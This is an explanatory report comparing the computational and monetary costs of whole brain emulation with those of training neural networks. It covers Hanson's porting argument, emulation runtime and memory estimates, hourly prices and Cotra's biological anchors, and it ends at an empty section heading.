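# Copying a brain versus training a network: the costs of emulation and machine learning compared

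## What does it mean to say that an emulation skips learning?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, meant to behave as that brain does and for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets the standard that such a model should match the brain's causal dynamics at whatever level of biological detail its builders choose. Roughly, researchers would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, trace the neurons and the synapses that connect them, and turn the map (the connectome) into a running program. They would use recordings from living brains to help set whatever the map leaves open. Rough models exist for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. By late 2025 nobody had mapped a whole mouse or human brain in enough detail to trace its synapses, and Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation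 Models*, considered no existing brain model fully faithful to the biology.

Machine learning instead produces capable software through training. Engineers set up an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters, which usually start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with data and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished network to get answers is called inference. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) complain in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a model in use learns "essentially *nothing*"; if the world changes, human experts have to rebuild it with new data. Children, by contrast, learn and act at the same time from birth. Dupoux and his co-authors mean this as a criticism of AI, but the split is convenient for adding up costs, because learning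 and use can be counted separately.

An emulation and a trained network also differ in what they contain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it was gone. An emulation skips learning in the sense that its builders copy what the writer's brain has already learned over a long time.

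Comparing the computation each approach needs requires two units that people often confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total, so it is measured in FLOP. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate, and it measures how much hardware a program keeps busy while it runs. A commenter on *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* quotes someone who put the brain at 10^16 "flops" and the training of the language model GPT-3 at 10^23 "flops", and who concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more than the brain. But the brain's figure is a rate and GPT-3's is a total, so dividing the total by the rate gives ten million seconds. On those numbers, training GPT-3 took as much computation as a brain does in about 116 days.

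Home heating involves the same trade-off. A fan heater is much cheaper to buy and install than a heat pump, but more expensive to run. To choose between them, a household needs to know the purchase prices and roughly how long the winters are, as well as the wattage.

### Hanson's porting argument

The case for copying a mind rather than creating one is much older than the current wave of machine learning. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), who had just spent nine years as an AI researcher, started from the idea that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. If so, computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew what program to run on them, but brains already contain such a program.

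Programmers who have old software that works and a new machine that cannot run it can study the software and write a new version, or they can port it. Porting requires knowing the language of the program but not how the program does what it does. An "upload", Robin Hanson's 1994 word for an emulation, would be a port of a brain. His later talk *The Age of Em* uses the closely related image of an emulator, a layer of code that makes the new computer look like the old one to the software, so that programmers can move the software without reading it.

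The argument rests on two factual premises. The first is that researchers can pick out small units of the brain, whether synapses, cells or clusters of cells, that have a limited range of internal states and limited ways of affecting each other, and can find a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes. Hanson thinks such a model has to exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brains tolerate small disturbances, but he grants that it may be hard to find. He thinks Roger Penrose's suggestion that quantum gravity plays a part in the brain is extremely unlikely. The second premise is that someone can take a real brain apart and identify every unit, its internal state and its connections. Good models of the parts, connected in the right arrangement, should together respond to inputs much as the original brain did, even if they get some details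 wrong.

This is a strong claim about what is possible in principle, and it requires no theory of thought or memory. The difficulty is how much "internal state" has to include. A programmer emulating an old chip usually has its documentation, but neuroscientists have none for the neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the electron microscopes used to trace wiring capture very little about receptors, ion channels and the other molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Inferring function from structure remains an unsolved problem. For this reason, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* splits the project into two largely independent problems, scanning and "functionalization". This report calls the second problem fitting, which means finding the parameters and rules of change that a scan does not supply. Hanson himself expected early attempts to go wrong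 at this point, producing almost-good-enough models that missed something like the hormonal regulation of emotion and probably went mad.

If fitting succeeds, though, it saves a great deal of learning. Hanson observed that copies of an upload don't need to be raised to adulthood or trained for a profession. A copy of a contract lawyer, in his example, could start on contracts the day it began to run. A copy skips only what the original had already learned, so an upload entering a new trade would still have to study it. Hanson also doubted that early technology could scan a child's brain and then correctly model how it would grow up.

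Hanson contrasted porting with a hand-designed AI, which somebody would have to understand in order to write. That contrast doesn't hold for trained networks. As the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) writes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, training "turns computation and data (along with other resources) into software" that nobody would otherwise know how to code. Emulation and training are now both ways to get a working mind without understanding it, so the choice between them depends much more on cost.

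Timing also matters, and here Hanson relied on the further premise that ordinary AI was progressing very slowly. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated until 2017, he reports asking researchers what share of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. At the conference where he began, veterans of the field roughly agreed with his own figure of 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Later answers varied more. Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training below 1%, and Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had passed human level before the twenty years started. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Hanson informally questioned about fifteen experts in all. He extrapolated linearly from the typical answer and estimated that AI would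 take two to four centuries to reach human ability.

Recent progress in AI has weakened that premise. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that by 2026 models were completing software engineering tasks that take a professional a full day, which is very hard to reconcile with a field that still had centuries to go. This doesn't undermine the porting argument, which depends on neuroscience and scanning, but slow AI progress is no longer a reason to expect emulations first.

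### What the copy inherits

An adult brain holds the results of evolution, development and a lifetime of experience, and a copy reproduces them all at once.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes evolution as an outer loop of optimization that runs over generations, with each animal's learning as an inner loop. Much of what animals can do comes from the outer loop. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt, too early to have learned these skills. Deer mice build the burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them.

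Zador calculates that the human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. The genome has about 3×10^9 nucleotides, enough for at most about a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 synapses. Specifying which neuron a synapse targets takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7×10^15 bits, hundreds of thousands of times what the genome can hold. Children must therefore inherit a compact set of rules for wiring a brain.

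Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used artificial networks to test whether a compact set of rules can carry a skill. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits, and a second, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's connection strengths from labels attached to each pair of neurons. They alternated between the two until the generated network worked well from the start. With no further training, it read 94% of new digits correctly, against about 98% for a network trained in the ordinary way. On a harder task with color photographs, a network generated with 92-fold compression scored 76%, against 89% for ordinary training. When trained further on the photographs, the generated network did not learn faster; it started further along the same learning curve. The experiment shows that compact rules can carry a skill,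 but it does not measure how much human genes carry, because it used small image classifiers and an efficient training algorithm in place of evolution.

Development has to turn the genome's rules into a brain. *The Genomic Code* (2024) argues that what the genome encodes is realized only as the organism grows, so the genome is not a blueprint. Part of that growth resembles training on data that the nervous system generates itself. Before vision begins, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina and travel on toward the cortex, where, according to *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, they combine with molecular cues to form a first map that sight later refines. When experimenters rerouted projections from the retina into the auditory pathway, patches resembling those of the visual cortex formed in the auditory cortex. Somebody who scans an adult brain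 gets the result of this development without having to reproduce the process.

Experience supplies the rest, such as a language, the faces of particular people and contract law. The brain stores what it learns in the same cells and synapses as what is innate. For example, young rats form place cells, neurons that fire at a particular spot, the first time they explore an open environment outside the nest, so the tendency to form them must be innate. But which cell stands for which spot is learned, and changes when the rat moves somewhere new. A scan can copy both without telling them apart. The distinction matters when estimating how much computation the copy has saved, because the usual reference points run from about 10^24 FLOP for one human lifetime to about 10^41 for all of evolution.

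A network with random parameters starts without any of this. Zador argues that its training has to stand in for both loops, so "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as supervised learning. He may understate how much structure networks start with. Engineers build some in by hand, as with convolutional networks, whose wiring is partly inspired by the visual cortex. Networks can also inherit structure. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, gave a language model a wiring pattern from an earlier "evolutionary" stage, then trained it on only 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). It matched or beat two closely comparable models, though the evolutionary stage also required computation.

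### The two bills

The costs can now go side by side. For an emulation:

**cost = fitting + scan + (running rate × time)**, or *F* + *S* + *e* × *t*

For a network:

**cost = training + (running rate × time)**, or *T* + *n* × *t*

Here *t* is the total running time across all copies, and *e* and *n* are the costs of running the emulation and the network per unit of time. All the terms need to be in the same unit, and money is the practical choice because much of the cost of a scan is for microscopes and human proofreading rather than computation. Multiplying FLOP/s by the running time and the price of a FLOP gives the cost of computation in money.

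Of the one-off terms, *F* arises only once for the whole field if researchers can learn how structure determines function and then apply that knowledge to any brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out the mapping in small animals and carrying it over to mammals, but whether it will transfer is still a matter of hope. If every new brain needed its own long round of adjustment, part of *F* would recur for each brain, and emulation would require something very like training after all. *S* applies to each brain scanned, but not to each copy. *T* works the same way for a network, since developers train it once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows. Free copying, which was central to Hanson's economics, therefore favors neither side. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure of *T* as the FLOP needed to train the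 final version of a system, which leaves out earlier failed runs and experiments. A fair comparison would treat the research behind *F* in the same way.

Many discussions of brains and computers cover only *e* and *n*. Older forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil emphasized the date when computers would match the brain's processing power, though both men knew that software would be a problem too. Carlsmith, writing for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, applies the software objection to machine learning, where hardware that can run a system is not enough because one also needs the data and hardware to train it. Training means running the system a very large number of times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself. Carlsmith's best guess was that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given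 the right software. The Fugaku supercomputer managed about 400 times that in 2020, but nobody had a program for it that could do a person's job.

His figure is also a functional estimate, covering any method that gets the tasks done, and copying the brain's mechanisms could take much more. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, saw little reason for the two requirements to be correlated. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), he argues that an AI built from scratch might only have to handle higher-level representations, while an emulation has to simulate billions of neural firings. So *e* may well be much larger than *n*.

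If only running rates mattered, copying would be the worse choice. But those rates leave out the cost of the training that has to supply a network's inheritance (*T*), and the costs of fitting (*F*) and scanning (*S*) that an emulation incurs instead. Even if an emulation cost a hundred times as much per hour to run as a network, it could still be cheaper for a short enough job, provided that fitting and scanning together cost less than training. If they cost more, the emulation would be more expensive for a job of any length.

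## How much computation does it take to run an emulated brain?

The running cost of an emulation (*e*) depends mainly on its runtime compute, the FLOP/s it needs to keep pace with a living brain. The usual way to estimate this is to multiply three numbers:

**runtime compute = number of elements × FLOP per update × updates per second**

The elements are the smallest parts that the model represents individually, such as synapses. A few numbers describe the state of each element, and the program recalculates them at short, fixed intervals. Modeling smaller elements takes more computation because there are more of them and because they change faster, so the program has to update them more often.

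*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) makes this calculation for a human brain at a range of fidelity levels. Six rows from its table show how steeply the required computation rises with fidelity.

| Fidelity level | Elements | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
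| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3×10^14 |

The population model tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. Each of its 10^13 connections requires one operation a hundred times a second, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s. A spiking network tracks the individual pulses, or spikes, that neurons send each other. Multiplying the factors for this model gives 10^19 FLOP/s, but Sandberg and Bostrom print 10^18, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats their figure.

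At the electrophysiology level, the model divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches of cell with their own voltage and ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost as 10^3 operations per compartment per millisecond, which would come to 10^21 FLOP/s. Their total of 10^22 FLOP/s follows only if each compartment needs 10^3 operations every tenth of a millisecond. This factor of ten hardly matters in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable".

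Which row applies depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that one level of detail can be modeled without tracking the levels below it. The currents in a computer chip can vary a little without changing any of the bits, so someone emulating an old computer needs to track only the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model of the large ones can't leave out the small ones. If the brain is like the computer at some level of detail, a model at that level is enough, but nobody has yet shown that such a level exists or where it is.

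In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolites. The computation required still varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some detail about proteins. The bottom row matters least in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and at best a few microseconds. They expect such simulations to help calibrate coarser models, but they don't expect anyone to run a brain that way.

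### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for two specific models. Their simple scenario uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. The only quantity that changes in such a neuron is its voltage, which rises with incoming current and leaks away between inputs. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Simulating one of these neurons takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A synapse in this scenario turns each arriving spike into a pulse of current with a fixed shape.

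In the moderately detailed scenario, every neuron has five compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which spikes use up a pool of resources that then recovers, so a synapse's effect can change during a burst.

The totals appear only as bars in a chart. For the simple scenario, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, offers a rough guide: an uncomplicated neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, which for 86 billion neurons comes to about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. For the detailed scenario, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the numbers from the data published with the 2025 report:

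- **Neurons:** 8.6×10^10 × 3.45×10^6 FLOP/s each = 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s
- **Synapses:** 1.7×10^14 × 8.0×10^4 FLOP/s each = 1.36×10^19 FLOP/s

Together they need about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s, of which synapses take 98%.

Claude, an AI model, drafted the appendices that contain most of the post's arithmetic, so the numbers need checking. The neuron figure and the total both agree with the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron figure works out at 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, within their range of a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The total fits their conclusion that a human emulation would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

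The 2025 estimate for neurons with Hodgkin–Huxley equations is far below the 10^22 in the 2008 electrophysiology row because it assumes fewer compartments per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000, while the 2025 scenario has five. Zanichelli and colleagues chose five as a plausible minimum for capturing how a neuron's branches process signals, and they warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

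The synapse count is almost as uncertain. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The neocortex, the best-measured region, has about 164 trillion by itself, so 170 trillion for the whole brain is probably too low. If the true number were 1,000 trillion, the total computation would be about six times higher.

Both scenarios leave out neuromodulators (chemicals such as hormones and neuropeptides that adjust whole circuits), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and long-term plasticity (the lasting changes in synapses through which a brain learns). Without long-term plasticity, an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories. The figure of 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s is therefore not an upper limit, because it covers a moderately detailed brain that lacks these features.

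### Skipping the idle synapses

Most of those operations are wasted. A time-based simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second when little is happening, so at well over 99.9% of its updates, a synapse has received no spike.

An event-driven simulation does the work only when a spike arrives:

1. For each synapse, the program stores the current state and the time of the last spike.
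2. It then leaves the synapse alone until another spike comes in.
3. When one does, the program looks up how much time has passed (Δt) and calculates in one go how far each quantity has drifted. A current *I*, for example, has decayed to *I* × exp(−Δt/τ), where τ is a constant that sets the speed of decay.
4. It adds the effect of the new spike, passes the resulting current to the receiving neuron, and stores the new state and time.

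According to the post, one such event takes about 100 operations, while a time-based update takes about 8. But the time-based program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, which takes 80,000 operations. If a synapse receives one spike a second, event-driven simulation therefore needs 800 times fewer operations. At three spikes a second, it needs about 270 times fewer.

The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons need as much computation as before. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage changes continuously, and no simple formula lets the program jump ahead to the next spike. The neurons still need 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s while the synapses fall to 1.7×10^16, so the total drops about 44-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven simulation reduces computation by several orders of magnitude even in the detailed scenario, but by their own per-neuron figure,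 the reduction for the human brain is less than two orders of magnitude.

Real programs would also lose some of the 44-fold saving, because chips have to send each other spikes and fetch data from scattered places in memory. The post gives a range of 10 to 50 times for the gain and describes the lower end as easier to defend, because the published tests it draws on used networks that fit on a single chip.

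Event-driven simulation also makes the number of compartments more important. In a time-based simulation, neurons account for 2% of the computation, so a modeler can add a few compartments to each without raising the total much. Once the program skips idle synapses, neurons account for nearly all of the arithmetic. With 500 compartments instead of five, neurons alone would need about 3×10^19 FLOP/s, and event-driven simulation would not reduce that figure.

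### Why memory becomes the limit

Dividing the required FLOP/s by a chip's advertised speed may underestimate how many chips an emulation needs. The H100's advertised speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s comes from its tensor cores, circuits that multiply the large, dense grids of numbers used in neural networks. According to the post, brain simulation is too sparse and irregular for tensor cores, so it would have to run on the chip's general-purpose cores. These reach 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 16-bit numbers.

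Zanichelli and colleagues compare their scenarios with the tensor-core speed of Colossus, about 10^20 FLOP/s, and find that it exceeds what the scenarios need. Without tensor cores, Colossus reaches about 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, slightly less than the detailed scenario needs.

About 209,000 H100s could do the arithmetic at 32 bits, but only if data reach the cores in time. In a time-based simulation, the chips have to read about 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, or 2.7×10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3×10^12 bytes per second, so keeping up would take nine million chips. The post lowers this to between 400,000 and one million by assuming that chips can reuse data they already hold. It mentions a tenfold saving from reuse, which would give 900,000, but doesn't derive the lower end.

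Event-driven simulation removes most of this traffic, since the program touches a synapse only when a spike arrives. It doesn't reduce the storage required. A synapse that stays silent for a minute needs no computation in that time, but the machine still has to store its strength for the next spike.

At 16 bytes per synapse, the brain's state fills 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In the post, adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles this to 5 petabytes, and shortening some of the numbers to 16 bits reduces it to about 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes takes around 44,000 H100s. Only about a quarter as many would be needed for the arithmetic.

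In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large computers would be able to hold a brain model in working memory within the foreseeable future, and that processing speed was "a more serious computational problem". Since then, processors have improved much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare two supercomputers, Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan of 2024. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only about 540 times the memory. If that trend continues, the cost of emulation will fall more slowly than the price of a FLOP suggests.

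### The price of an hour

The post gives a range of 3×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for one emulation in real time, and 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip per hour, its three cases look like this:

| Case | Synapses removed | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | none | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | a moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
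| Optimistic | most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The post's FLOP/s range is half what it should be, because the post halves the number of operations to account for 16-bit arithmetic running twice as fast. Lower precision makes the chip faster but doesn't change the number of operations. The correct range is about 6×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The central case also divides by the chip's faster 16-bit speed, which counts the same saving twice and gives about 5,000 chips for the arithmetic instead of 10,000. These errors don't affect the prices, because memory requires more chips than the arithmetic does in every case.

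The assumption about removed synapses matters more. The central case relies on pruning, which deletes the weakest connections to save memory. According to the post, nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. Pruning also seems ill-suited to a copy whose whole advantage is that it keeps what the original brain had learned. The pessimistic estimate of $80,000 is fairer for an emulation that keeps every synapse. The figure would be nearly $500,000 with 1,000 trillion synapses, and similar with 500 compartments per neuron.

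Schons also estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs (graphics processors such as the H100), and he too identifies memory as the bottleneck. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because his assumes the simplest possible neurons, while the post's assumes more detailed ones and relies on event-driven programming and pruning to fit them on the same number of chips.

In the central case, a year of continuous running costs about $350 million, but the emulated person might do more than a year of thinking in that time. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. Real time allows 100 microseconds per step, and five times human speed allows 20, which leaves a little time for communication. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation takes. At five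 times human speed, an hour of the emulation's own time might cost as little as $8,000 if the chips work at their theoretical peak.

### What a real machine managed

Actual simulations at this scale have fallen far short of the theoretical peak. The largest, which Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published in 2024, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that the run covered about five minutes of biological time, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed.

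Lu and colleagues had to simplify a great deal to get that far. They used single-compartment integrate-and-fire neurons. Each had about 600 synapses on average, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 224 terabytes in total, which left less than five bytes per synapse. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from scans of one author's brain that were far too coarse to show single cells, so it wasn't a copy of anyone's wiring.

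An earlier simulation, which Yamazaki and colleagues described in 2021, was slower still. It modeled the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer, which was capable of about 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s. If speed scaled in proportion to the machine's computing power, real time would have required about 6.5×10^18 FLOP/s, even though the model covered only one part of the brain and used simple neurons.

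Both projects were feasibility studies, and neither used an H100. Better programs on newer chips should do much better. For now, though, anyone budgeting for an emulation has a calculation that 20,000 chips should run one in real time or faster, and a measurement in which 14,000 older chips ran a far simpler brain at about 1/100 of real time. The estimate of $40,000 an hour therefore depends on much software that nobody has written yet.

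### Why a copy can't use the cheaper number

All of these figures are far above Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. The full version of his study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compares several ways of reaching an estimate. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance on tasks, and he finds results between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Another takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

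Such a low number could be enough. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second and the program uses six operations to process it, the total is about 10^15 FLOP/s. The detailed scenario uses about 100 operations per spike, even when it is event-driven, and simulating the continuous voltage changes inside neurons then takes about 18 times as much computation as all the synapses together. Much of that computation may be unnecessary for an emulated person to write a good contract.

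An emulation can't leave out this biological detail, though, because its knowledge comes from a scan of particular cells and synapses, and only a model with matching parts can use that information. The software assumed in Carlsmith's estimate need not have any part that corresponds to a given synapse, so developers would have to produce it another way, most obviously by training, which copying was meant to avoid. It may also be possible to derive this less demanding program from a finished emulation, but compressing the emulation would take additional resources.

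The population model in the 2008 table also needs just 10^15 FLOP/s, and its components at least represent parts of the brain. But it averages over groups of neurons. John Fiala, who proposed the levels at the workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least a spiking network.

Carlsmith also assumes that the calculation has all the memory and communication it needs. For an emulation, memory determines the number of chips. Ten H100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, even without their tensor cores, but they would hold only 800 gigabytes. The synapses in the detailed scenario take up more than three thousand times as much.

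The gap could still narrow. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, suggests that the task may be easier than people assume if simulating the brain at the level of circuits is enough. Such scale separation would lower the cost of both scanning the brain and running the emulation. Researchers would have to demonstrate it by experiment, for instance by simulating a small animal's brain at two levels of detail and checking whether the coarser version still behaves like the animal. Until then, comparisons with machine learning should use the estimate for a model that includes synapses, which is around 10^18 FLOP/s and tens of thousands of chips.

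## How much computation went into the learning that the copy inherits?

An emulation might cost $40,000 an hour or more to run, but its builders don't have to repeat the learning already stored in the brain they copy. One can estimate how much computation that learning took by treating the brain as a computer and multiplying its estimated speed by the time it spent learning. The result depends mostly on when one starts counting. Counting from birth gives about 10^24 FLOP, and counting from the first animals with neurons gives about 10^41.

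Both figures come from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative AI is one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used the natural processes that produced human intelligence as reference points, or anchors.

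### One lifetime

The lifetime anchor multiplies Carlsmith's functional estimate for the brain by the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, which Cotra puts at about 32 years:

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

The total depends much more on the assumed rate of computation than on the person's age. Someone scanned at 64 instead of 32 would have done only twice as much computing, whereas Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts the total for 32 years anywhere between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. At the 10^18 FLOP/s of an emulation, the same 32 years would come to 10^27 FLOP, although the person would have learned no more.

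Cotra expected a network to need more computation to learn than a child does. She set her median at about 1,000 times the anchor, or 10^27 FLOP, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Her best evidence was how much experience networks need. A person would take about 3,000 years, or roughly 100 lifetimes, to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota went through about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, about 10,000. Cotra also reasoned that training a larger network takes more computation, both because each step takes more and because the network needs more data.

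She also argues that human-made artifacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. This argument is weaker, because 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need, so it may include part of that difference.

Her remaining reason is that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a network would have to learn. If so, some of the learning happened before the 32 years began.

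### All of evolution

The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since neurons appeared:

**10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP**

The 10^21 is roughly the number of nematodes, a group of tiny worms, alive at any moment, though estimates run from 10^20 to 10^22. Cotra uses them as a stand-in for human ancestors because she thinks the average ancestor over this period was also tiny and lived in a population of similar size. Most of the animals she counts left no human descendants, but they belong in the total because natural selection works through some animals leaving more descendants than others.

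The 10^4 FLOP/s is for a single worm. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so that rate allows a little over one operation per synapse per second. Larger brains add little. Today's human population would contribute about 7×10^24 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's rate, somewhat less than the 10^25 from nematodes, and there were far fewer people for nearly all of history.

Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago but later writes of roughly a billion years. These come to 1.9×10^16 and 3.2×10^16 seconds, so the total should be two or three times higher. This error is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the number of worms.

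Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate by counting insects. They assumed that 10^19 insects each have 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. The coarsest neuron models they consider need about one FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating all these neurons for a billion years would take 3×10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. The most detailed models need about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which raises the total to 3×10^51 FLOP.

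Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate the billion years in one year. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. Even with that correction, the estimate spans ten orders of magnitude, depending on the level of detail simulated.

### Cotra's forecasts between the anchors

Cotra put little weight on either anchor. She had more confidence in an estimate based on how neural networks scale:

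**training compute = model's FLOP per second × horizon in seconds × number of data points**

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Feedback comes almost immediately when a model predicts the next word of a text, but it might take months or years for a skill such as learning a new profession. Larger models also need more data. Cotra's central estimate was that a model with *P* parameters needs 1,700 × *P*^0.8 data points.

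Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a fairly small model, with 3×10^9 parameters and running at 10^11 FLOP/s. The formula gives about 6.5×10^10 data points and about 2×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020.

For a transformative model, she assumed about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and 3×10^14 parameters. She spread every input over a range and got these medians:

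| Hypothesis | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a person's first 32 years | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | one parameter per byte of the genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

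The last 10% went to the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough.

In the genome hypothesis, researchers imitate evolution by searching over compact instructions for building a brain instead of over all its connections. The human genome fills about 750 megabytes, so the model would have 7.5×10^8 parameters, with a horizon of one to 32 years. Cotra doubted that engineers could quickly design a network this compact, because each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations a second, far more than in an ordinary network. She also calculated that if such designs worked, a model that learned new games like a person would have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had made one.

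These forecasts date from 2020, and some of the evidence behind them is out of date. Cotra argued against the lifetime anchor on the grounds that companies could already afford training runs of that size but had not produced anything transformative. She wrote that GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. The models that were completing day-long software tasks by 2026 are much more useful than GPT-3. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) already considered her estimates less informative than they had been, because forecasters could extrapolate from real systems instead.

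### Where was the learning done?

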